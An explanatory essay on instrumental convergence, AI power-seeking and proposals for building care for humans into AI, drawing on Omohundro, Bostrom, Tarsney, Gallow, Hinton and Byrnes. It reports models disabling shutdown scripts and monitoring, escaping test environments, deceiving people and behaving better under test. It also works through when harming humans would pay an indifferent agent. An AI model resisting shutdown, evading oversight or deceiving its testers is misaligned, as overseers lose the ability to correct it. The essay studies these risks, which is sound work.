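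When a reader asked Byrnes what would change his mind, he said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and still got an AI that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language, but the model still behaved decently. He said he might still find a way to explain either result. Today's language models are not examples of either result, because they all begin by learning from people.

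## How an indifferent agent could come to harm humans

A superintelligent agent that gave human life no weight would have no objection to killing people, but it would still need a reason to do it, and if it had no natural desires, it would lack many of the usual reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. On this view, humans like to rule one another because their ancestors gained food and mates by rising in rank. A machine has no such ancestors, so it could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule anybody.

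*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* contains a similar objection. Heylighen sees no reason for a language model to want to survive or grow at people's expense, because it has no body to keep alive and takes its goals from its user.

The objection doesn't apply to enhanced humans, who would probably inherit the desires for rank and political rule on Arnhart's list. For machines, it supports Yudkowsky's complaint about films in which robots rebel. But people often harm each other without any wish to dominate. A factory owner might dump solvents in a river to save the cost of disposal, with no desire to rule the people downstream. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how a test's scorer worked.

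### Goals that help with other goals

In 2008 Omohundro gave a reason to expect trouble even from machines that don't seek power for its own sake. He borrowed his reasoning from microeconomics, as Chin (2026) explains in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Omohundro argued that an efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, would try to become more efficient, stop anyone from changing that goal, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay switched on until the game ends, even though it has no survival instinct.

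Bostrom, who developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, dislikes Omohundro's term "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most adults in modern countries file their taxes because the penalties for not filing would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to file. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, finds a similar idea in Aristotle, who held that an end can make certain conditions necessary. A bed has to bear people's weight if they are to sleep on it, even though the bed has no desires. Likewise, an AI that got its goal from a user would need much the same things to achieve it as an animal that got the same goal from evolution.

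Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future usually has a reason to survive, because it can do more for the goal if it still exists. It need not care about any particular body. A program that can copy itself might let people delete one copy if another would carry on the work. Bostrom thinks preserving the goal matters more to such agents than preserving the individual. An agent's makers are the people most likely to change its goal, so they may be the first people it has a reason to deceive.

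*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this part of the thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. That may be right, but Arbital's paperclip maximizer would probably still refuse to let anyone change its goal, because it chooses its actions by how many paperclips they will produce.

The agent would compete with everyone else for resources. People accumulate much of what they own for status, but Bostrom thinks even a machine with no rivals would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount. With advanced technology, it could use extra matter and energy to think faster, make backups and build defenses. Even if it cared only about one small patch of ground, it could use a planet's worth of computers to work out how best to arrange that patch.

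Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a machine that wanted only to solve a famous problem in mathematics would want the resources that humans live on. Knowing that humans objected, it would also see them as a threat. Humans might be as unable to negotiate with it as chimpanzees are with humans. The article quotes Yudkowsky's remark that such an AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but can use your atoms for something else. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state a bleaker conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

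Researchers have found some behavior in language models that resembles self-preservation. Chin describes tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. Models also resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them that they would never run again.

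These results fit Omohundro's argument, but the large differences between companies' models suggest that having a goal is not enough to cause resistance. Palisade suggests that reinforcement learning on math and programming may reward models for getting around obstacles. If so, o3 may have treated the script as another obstacle, without working out that it needed to survive. Emphasizing the goal does seem to make resistance more likely, though. In Apollo Research's tests, another OpenAI model, o1, tried to disable its monitoring about 5 percent of the time when its instructions stressed pursuing its goal, and less than 1 percent of the time when they didn't.

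### When killing people would pay

An agent whose goal is to make as much steel as possible might have two plans. One yields 1,000 tons and harms nobody. The other yields 1,001 tons but powers the mill by flooding a valley, which drowns 500 people. If the agent gives lives no weight, it floods the valley to gain one more ton. It would have chosen the harmless plan if that had yielded 1,002 tons, so it isn't acting out of cruelty.

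Even slight concern for people would change the agent's choice. If it counted each death as a loss of 0.01 tons, the 500 deaths would subtract 5 tons from the value of the flood, leaving 996, and it would choose the harmless plan. Any weight above 0.002 tons per death would be enough. That is far too little for a human life, but it is enough here because the flood would gain the agent only one extra ton.

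People might also be able to stop the flood. Suppose that if they do, the agent gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that they stop it, flooding the valley pays only when

(1 − *p*) × 1,001 > 1,000

which means *p* must be below about 0.1 percent. An agent that was 99 percent sure of success would leave the valley alone. But if the flood would yield 2,000 tons, it would pay whenever the chance of being stopped was below 50 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other yields, along with the weight per death that would be needed to protect the valley if nobody could stop the agent.

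| Yield of the harmful plan (tons) | It pays if the chance of being stopped is below | Weight per death needed to prevent it if nobody can stop it (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.1% | more than 0.002 |
| 1,100 | 9% | more than 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 50% | more than 2 |
| 10,000 | 90% | more than 18 |

Whether an indifferent agent kills people depends on how much more it can gain by killing them than by sparing them, and on how likely people are to stop it. An agent with a faint concern for humans would give up a small gain to avoid killing them, but not a large one. Humans facing an agent too powerful to stop would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures, and if that agent had no concern for them at all, it would kill them for any gain, however small.

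The agent's behavior could therefore change without any change in its values. It might cooperate for years while people had a good chance of stopping it, then flood the valley once that chance fell far enough. Bostrom makes this point about a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". So an agent's good conduct while people can still control it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't.

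The harmless plan might also fail. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will shut the agent down even when it behaves well, the harmless plan yields only 900 tons on average. A flood that yields 1,001 tons is then the better plan whenever the chance of being stopped is below about 10 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. Threatening to shut down an agent only when it does harm gives it a reason to behave, but if people seem likely to shut it down anyway, it has a reason to get rid of them. This is a problem for its makers, who would want to be able to switch off even a well-behaved machine if they found a fault in it.

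A real superintelligent agent would compare many more than two plans. It might discover a harmless one that nobody else had thought of and that was more productive than all the others. But its ranking would not favor harmless plans, so it would spare people only if the most productive plan happened to spare them.

### Would most agents seek power?

The steel agent wants as much steel as it can get, so it has an obvious use for power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney asks whether agents in general have a use for power. He imagines an agent that always maximizes expected utility and whose final goals are picked at random, without favoring any outcome. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of those outcomes.

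Suppose a door on the left leads to a choice of tea or coffee, and a door on the right leads only to coffee. Half of all random agents prefer tea, so they go left. The other half prefer coffee and can get it through either door, so they toss a coin. Overall, three quarters go left. Tarsney shows that practically every random agent will take an option that improves its chances of getting whatever it might want, as extra money or electricity roughly does. He argues similarly that survival normally leaves an agent with more options, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing.

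Most real choices open up some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the argument often fails to predict anything. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two devices. The first lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose the first device, which is certain to satisfy it, because the second would do so only 5/6 of the time. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't say which device a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals came from. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which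 one random agents will tend to choose.

Near-absolute power is different because it would let an agent get almost anything it wanted. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents of this type unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for total control and seeking it is dangerous, the thesis might be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

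Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. An agent that wanted the land people live on would be in this sort of conflict with them.

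Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. He therefore asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were random. He finds that, for any two actions she might take, her desires are equally likely to favor either.

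When Sia has more than two options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and that give her more choices later. In many cases she is also more likely to keep her present desires. He finds no general bias toward survival or gathering resources, and the bias toward having more choices later can lead her to risk her life. Suppose Sia can choose safety, which ends a game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Most of the possible strategies begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

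Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because Gallow lets Sia care about how she gets an outcome. In the example with the doors, she might prefer coffee from the right-hand room to the same coffee from the left. She then has three possible results to rank, two of them on the left, so she is still more likely to go left, but with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4.

Gallow thinks that these biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. But he also shows that if Sia has three options and her desires are random, she has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each one, which is an enormous risk if one of them would wipe out humanity. The guaranteed minimum falls quickly as options are added, to about 0.2 percent with ten, though the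 real chance could be much higher. Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

The random desires in Gallow's model are also stranger than most goals. Knowing how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict how much she would like a world with a million and one. Developers are more likely to give an AI an orderly goal, such as making more of something, and more resources usually help with that. Developers are also more likely than a random draw to give it some concern for people. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real AIs will have random goals, and Gallow ends by calling for research into what real AIs will want.

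David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that pursuing power is very different from pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This is a good reason not to predict catastrophe just because power is useful. But an agent indifferent to human life would lack the most important of these values. Thorstad's point is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent, and gives less reason to think an indifferent one would be safe.

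In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) objects to an earlier step in the argument. He argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the main accounts philosophers have offered undermine its frightening conclusions. It is less clear that this objection affects an agent like the steelmaker, which simply picks the plan with the highest expected yield.

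### Obstacles without end

Heylighen doubts that any agent could carry out the plans that instrumental convergence seems to require. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, software bugs and nesting birds as well as every living human. It would need a remedy for each, and these would interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal because of termites would make rust a bigger problem. He concludes that no intelligence, however great, could complete the task.

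An agent can remove some obstacles without planning for all of them, so this objection is good only against a machine that plans for everything. A farmer can't list everything that might harm his crops, but he still sprays for locusts. Companies pursuing profit and states pursuing security also have open-ended goals, and they act without a complete list of threats. If an agent began with the most obvious obstacles, people who could switch it off might be among the first.

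Heylighen argues, more reassuringly, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets and weather, because the information needed for accurate forecasts often doesn't exist. If that is right, even a superintelligent agent might be unable to rule out that humans would stop it. It would then have no reason to flood the valley for one extra ton, because doing so is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure of success. But a plan that doubled its output would need only slightly better than even odds.

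### Limited goals

If an agent wanted exactly 1,000 tons of steel, and could get enough from either a harmless plan or one that caused a harmful flood, it would value the two plans equally. Any chance that people would stop the flood would make it prefer the harmless plan. A limited goal can therefore remove the agent's reason to prefer the harmful plan without making it care about people. But if nobody could stop the flood, the agent would have no reason to avoid it and might pick that plan at random.

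Bostrom warns that even a limited goal can lead to unlimited activity. An agent that wants 32 paperclips can make them and count them, but it might have miscounted, so it can keep using more resources to become slightly more certain. Suppose it values only having made the 32 paperclips, it starts with a one-in-a-million doubt, and each check halves the doubt. Every check is then worth doing. If each check instead uses up a billionth of the value of success, the agent stops after nine, because a tenth would gain less than it used up. A bounded goal is therefore much safer if using resources also means giving up something the agent cares about.

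Agents with short-term goals have less use for power. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk. An agent can also have a long-term goal but care less about later results. If it values a ton of steel next year at 40 percent of a ton today, a harmful plan that yields 2,000 tons in a year is worth only 800 tons today, so it prefers 1,000 tons now. However, Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future at a steady rate could still expand forever, because it discounts what it must give up for later expansion as well as what it gains.

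Short-term goals also don't prevent harms that are quick and easy. The milk agent has no reason to take over a country, but it might run over a pedestrian to save a few seconds. Thorstad quotes a worse example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumors because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons, though an indifferent agent could have given the same answer.

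A risk-averse agent would rather have a certain gain than gamble on a larger one. Suppose the steelmaker values steel by the square root of the amount, so that 2,000 tons is worth only about 1.4 times as much to it as 1,000. It would then choose the flood, which yields 2,000 tons, only if the chance of being stopped were below about 29 percent, compared with 50 percent before. For a more risk-averse agent, the chance would have to be even lower.

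But caution protects people only if attacking them is riskier than leaving them alone. An agent that expected humans to interfere might think it safer to disarm them first. Gallow finds that Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance, but he is not convinced that this favors attacking humans, since a world without them might not be more predictable, and the outcome of an attempt to remove them could depend on how they fought back.

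### Whether "predator" is the right word

The steelmaker is an amoral predator once flooding the valley benefits it. But it has no use for the people who live there, whereas an eagle needs the rabbits it hunts. "Predator" in the ordinary sense better fits Russell's cancer machine, which needs human bodies, and it would also fit an agent that cheated people out of their savings. An agent that killed people because they might switch it off would be more like a government that attacks a neighboring country for fear of being attacked.

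The word "predator" also suggests that preying on others is part of the agent's nature. A wolf has to eat meat, so farmers can't make it harmless by offering it something else. An indifferent agent might leave people alone indefinitely if they could ensure that harming them would hinder its goals more than help. "Predator" is therefore a reasonable name for what such an agent could become if it had enough power and enough to gain, but it is a misleading name for indifference itself.

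## Whether care for humans can be built into an AI

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with great intelligence. People usually cite it as a warning, but it also implies that a superintelligent agent could care deeply about humans. Its makers would have to give it strong concern for them. Faint concern might be enough to prevent harm when the agent had little to gain, but a more capable agent could find harmful plans that gained it much more. The makers would also want the concern to last as the agent learned and perhaps rewrote itself, and they would need a way to check that it was real.

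### Hinton's maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on artificial neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He said that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and get more control, and he didn't expect people to succeed in keeping it submissive. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

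Parental attachment is a sensible model of care for Hinton to choose because it works even between very unequal parties. It is less convincing as a model of control, since a baby can get its mother out of bed but she decides what it eats and where it lives. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, one of Hinton's slides at a later talk in Toronto had AI wanting humans to realize "their full but rather limited potential".

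The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. In My Big Plunge's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns*, she argues for AI that preserves everyone's dignity and agency. This is a good objection to living under AI mothers, but an AI that treated adults like toddlers would still be much safer than an indifferent one. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* reported that by August 2026 Li was describing AI as a tool and asking for "science, not science fiction". A tool wouldn't need maternal instincts, but a superintelligent agent might, because it pursues goals.

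TechCentral.ie calls Hinton's metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. Hinton could drop that assumption without changing his proposal, since a father who gets up at night would be an equally good model.

Hinton repeated the idea in 2026 and added to it. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems, he said that people must make AIs care about humans more than about themselves. He thought this might be possible "because we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). In Toronto he said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal the best he could do so far.

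He has also compared choosing training data to raising a child, saying that nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. The Ukrainian news report *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот*, from Главком, quotes the remark. Developers could leave such material out of training data today, but that would only remove some bad examples. A model that had never read about cruelty might also be worse at recognizing it.

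Hinton has not explained how to build the maternal instinct. Zenodelic.ai (2026), in the press release *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI; They're Ready for Testing*, claims to have a method. Its framework would give a language model a map of its "self" and attach human welfare and user safety to that map at the highest strength, so that they outrank the model's own survival. The company said only that the design was ready for testing and gave no results. Ranking human welfare highest also doesn't define it, and defining it is likely to be hard, since the programmer in Petersen's example couldn't specify even a simple object like a paperclip.

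### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants engineers to wire AI systems so that they can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within strict guardrails. These would range from broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, to simple rules, such as not running people over or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares the guardrails to instincts, and points out that parental instincts also lead people to look after helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

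A strict guardrail rules out a plan, whereas a desire to keep people alive can be outweighed. If the steelmaker counted each death as a loss of 3 tons of steel, it would still drown 500 people to gain 2,000 tons, because their deaths would count as a loss of only 1,500 tons. A strict guardrail against drowning people would stop it no matter how much steel it could gain.

However, a guardrail protects people only from the harms it covers. The rule about the knife is precise but narrow. Empathy would cover nearly all harms, but nobody knows how to build it into an AI. If the steelmaker wanted only steel, it would also have reason to find a loophole in the rules, or to build a second machine without them. LeCun and Hinton agree less than LeCun suggested, because LeCun's guardrails include subservience, which Hinton expects to fail.

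### Training a character on written principles

Developers can also describe a good character in words and train a model to have it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell. Under it, Claude should be honest, care about the people it deals with and others its actions affect, and not undermine human oversight of AI. The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the reasons for its values. Claude helps turn the document into training data by writing conversations in which the principles matter, drafting answers that fit them, and ranking alternative answers.

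This method avoids some of the difficulty of defining human welfare, because the model has already learned from human writing roughly what people mean by kindness and harm. But Byrnes's objection to character training still applies if the model's concepts drift far from those in human writing.

It is hard to say how well the constitution works. A direct test would compare two models that differed only in whether they were trained on it. In the closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI disappeared after narrow training on bad advice. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models were reluctant to work for harmful causes is a little more encouraging, since that reluctance probably came from training.

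Egan reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, although nobody had prompted it to. A written commitment to honesty evidently doesn't guarantee honest behavior, though the model might have behaved worse without one. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel described the agents that had escaped from their tests as "amoral" rather than evil, and said they were only trying to complete their goals.

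### Byrnes on sympathy and approval

Byrnes doubts that any AI can become superintelligent by imitating humans, so he looks for a source of kindness that would work in a goal-directed machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that someone has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a machine on the same principles. The machine is powerful and ruthless, and other groups will probably build their own within a year or two. Its programmers ask him what to write in its reward function, which determines which experiences count as rewarding.

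Byrnes thinks innate drives serve as a reward function in humans. For example, eating when hungry is rewarding, and other drives eventually lead people to feel compassion and want to follow social norms. If programmers understood those drives, they could perhaps give a machine similar ones.

His account of the drives is a hypothesis about the brain, and he calls it a sketch. He worked it out from general principles of neuroscience and learning algorithms, then used it to explain everyday behavior. The experiments on voles and mice don't test it.

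According to the hypothesis, it is rewarding to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that a friend feels bad. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward comes from the same mechanism when the friend's feelings are about oneself, as when a pupil sees her favorite teacher smile at her answer. With enemies, the signs change. It becomes rewarding to think that an enemy is suffering, which he calls Schadenfreude Reward, and to annoy an enemy on purpose, which he calls Provocation Reward. A simplified formula covers all four:

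reward = attitude toward the other person × how good that person seems to feel

The attitude is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a woman's attitude toward her sister is 2 and her sister's happiness is 3, she gets a reward of 6. If her attitude toward a rival is −1 and the rival's happiness is 3, she gets a reward of −3. If the rival's happiness falls to −3, she gets a reward of 3.

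Approval Reward can lead people beyond wanting praise to taking pride in being honest or kind even when they are alone. This eventually happens as they learn to imagine how someone they admire would judge them. That person needn't be present or even real. Byrnes mentions people who care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character.

### How the drives could enter a reward function

The machine would first need concepts of human emotions that its programmers could find inside it. Byrnes leans toward letting it watch many videos of people. It would form such concepts to predict what people do, and the programmers would then look for the concepts and label them. A complete model of human emotions would make this easier, but nobody has one, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

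The machine would also have to use these concepts when it met or thought about people. Programs that detect human faces and voices could signal to the reward function that a person was present, and the machine might earn some reward just for paying attention to people. Finally, its thoughts about their feelings would have to trigger the two friendly rewards. Watching videos could produce sympathy, but approval would require live conversation, where the machine might solve a problem and hear the person say "great!" Unlike parents of teenagers, the programmers could choose whose approval counted.

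Sympathy alone would be dangerous. A machine that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap them to tables and give them heroin, or replace them with hedonium (matter arranged to maximize pleasure). Byrnes hopes that approval would prevent this by making the machine proud of respecting people's wishes. Very strong sympathy would overwhelm that pride, and very weak sympathy would have no effect. He argues that some strength in between should work, but he doesn't know which.

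Suppose the machine values a plan at *s* times the pleasure it produces, minus any effort or shame, where *s* is the strength of its sympathy. Treating a sick patient produces 10 units of pleasure and takes 2 units of effort, so the machine does it only if *s* is above 0.2. Drugging a town against its will produces 1,000 units of pleasure and 500 of shame, so the machine does it only if *s* is above 0.5. The machine behaves well if *s* is between 0.2 and 0.5. But if it later invents a drug that produces 10,000 units of pleasure for the same shame, it drugs the town whenever *s* is above 0.05. Any sympathy strong enough to make it treat the patient would then also make it drug the town. Greater ability could therefore undo a balance that once worked, unless the machine's shame grew along with the harm it could do.

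The machine could also get what it wants by gradually changing social norms while obeying all of them, until people no longer objected to a life on heroin. Byrnes argues both sides of this in an imaginary dialogue. The optimist's best answer is that pride can involve foresight too, so a machine that cared about its influence on the world might notice the norms drifting and stop it. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable.

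### Whom the machine would care about

A machine with sympathy could still leave humans out of its moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings matter to it. It would then be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It could also make the circle too wide, and divert resources from humans to the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes thinks that people have innate detectors for other humans, which respond to cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ about the cases in between, such as flies. Someone may think of bees as little machines, then start to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. He also speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, people in the Near East reacted socially to realistic images, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed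 their statues.

The circle can also shrink because sympathy hurts, so people often ignore someone's suffering to feel better. Accurate face detectors wouldn't prevent this in a machine, because the machine would already have recognized the person whose suffering it ignored.

Byrnes would tune the machine to care about people specifically and rely on people's concern for animals to benefit them. This choice is moral as well as technical, and Singer would presumably object to it.

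### Kindness without a balance of power

Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether the desire for approval can restrain a being that nobody can punish. When he feels tempted to lie, he often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent agent could plan lies that nobody would ever discover, so it might not feel that shame. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Kindness that depends on approval would fail to protect people, much as Hume's rules of justice fail to protect those too weak to punish mistreatment.

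On the other side, Byrnes also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him, even if he knows it will annoy them. So he thinks he mainly wants to live up to his picture of himself as an honest person. Also, someone who cares how a cartoon character would judge him can't brainwash the character.

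He distinguishes this pride from a fear of getting caught, which would only make a ruthless machine wait for a better plan. He concludes that some kindness can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motives develop in the right way. His evidence is mostly introspection, though he has never been vastly more powerful than everyone around him. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, as a powerful man who stayed fairly sane and humble, but Lee's power was not absolute. The same worry applies to posthumans, who could keep every human drive and still have nobody left to feel ashamed in front of.

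Byrnes explains how the right motives might develop by describing two ways to become a proud wine connoisseur. One person might take up wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Another might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of resembling them. Byrnes expects the second kind of pride to be more useful in a machine. A machine that hated being confused and loved working things out might come to admire honest, clear thinkers and want to be like them.

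His favorite plan is therefore to build a machine like a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people its conclusions even if they didn't like them. This would instill honesty more directly than kindness, so the machine would still need sympathy. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the others he knows of are worse.

### Rivalry and partiality

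Human-like drives could bring hostility along with kindness. In Byrnes's hypothesis, spite is sympathy with the sign reversed, and the wish for approval also produces status-seeking. The vasopressin experiments on voles are broadly consistent with this concern. An AI that inherited all the human drives might compete with people for rank or treat some of them as enemies.

Byrnes thinks programmers should leave out the two hostile rewards, most simply by fixing the machine's attitude toward everyone as positive. The machine could still fight a bully, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason. Caring AIs could likewise protect people from rogue ones, as Hinton hopes, without hating anybody, which partly answers a worry about his proposal. But Byrnes warns that a machine without any spite might misread spiteful people, since people may understand an emotion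 in others by briefly simulating it. The machine might therefore need a very small amount of spite, or some only during training.

A machine whose attitudes toward people were all fixed as positive could still care more about some people than others. If its attitude toward its owner were 10 and its attitude toward a stranger were 1, it would spare the owner 1 unit of suffering rather than spare the stranger 9. Maternal instincts are even more partial, since a mother usually puts her own baby first. The Decoder reports that Hinton sees room for international cooperation because every country wants AI to support people rather than replace them. However, each country might build an AI mother for its own citizens, and two such AIs could fight over something that both populations needed.

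### Whether the care would last

At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code should keep its care for humans for the same reason a mother would keep the instinct that wakes her when her baby cries (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?*). She may want to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. In 2025 he had claimed only that "most" such AIs would want to keep their care for humans.

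This is the same reasoning as Gandhi's refusal of the pill, and it works if the AI wants people to be well, but not if it mainly wants to be rid of an unpleasant signal. In that case, the AI could delete the part of itself that made human suffering unpleasant, just as a father who only wants the crying to stop can put in earplugs. People who look away from suffering already do a milder version of this. So it matters a great deal whether training on rewards produces concern for people or only a desire for the rewards. Byrnes thinks his plans would survive self-modification if they worked at all, but admits he hasn't considered this very carefully.

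Learning could change a machine's care for humans even if the machine never changed its own code. Byrnes describes a dilemma for programmers who use signals to teach a machine what is good and bad. If they keep sending the signals, new technology will eventually make the signals reward the wrong thing, such as a smile produced by a drug. If they stop, the machine's understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned about good and bad may no longer mean the same thing. For example, a machine that learned to protect people before anyone had made an upload, a digital copy of a person's mind, would have to decide whether uploads were people.

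Byrnes dislikes both options but mostly favors continuing the signals, as happens in human life. He hopes that a machine that only thinks and talks to people would postpone part of the problem, but he warns that thinking hard about philosophy could also change the machine's concepts.

### Telling care from its imitation

According to Главком, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that language models only imitate the speech of real beings by predicting the next word. An imitation of care would protect people as well as real care if it lasted in every situation, but it would be dangerous if it stopped when it was no longer useful.

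Byrnes suspects that training favors this kind of imitation. People immediately approve of a machine that seems honest, whether or not it is, so seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest.

Tests of behavior may not reveal whether an AI cares about humans or only pretends to. Magdaleno writes that Hinton warned in Tenerife of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. An AI might notice that people were testing it and behave better until the test ended. Suppose half of all AIs care and half only pretend. If caring AIs pass a test 99 percent of the time and pretenders pass 95 percent of the time, an AI that passes is only about 51 percent likely to care. After it passes ten independent tests, the probability is still about 60 percent. If pretenders failed to recognize the test half the time and so passed only 50 percent of the time, ten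 passes would raise the probability to about 99.9 percent.

Researchers might do better by looking inside the machine. Byrnes's design would help a little, because programmers would already have labeled its concepts of human emotions. But an active concept of suffering wouldn't prove that the machine cares, since a con man also thinks about a widow's loneliness. A better test might follow Anthropic's experiment on emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers would weaken the pattern that seems to represent concern and check whether the machine's plans become more harmful. They would first have to find the right pattern, and Hinton warned that AIs may develop internal languages that people can't follow. He thinks people have little time left to intervene while they still understand the machines.
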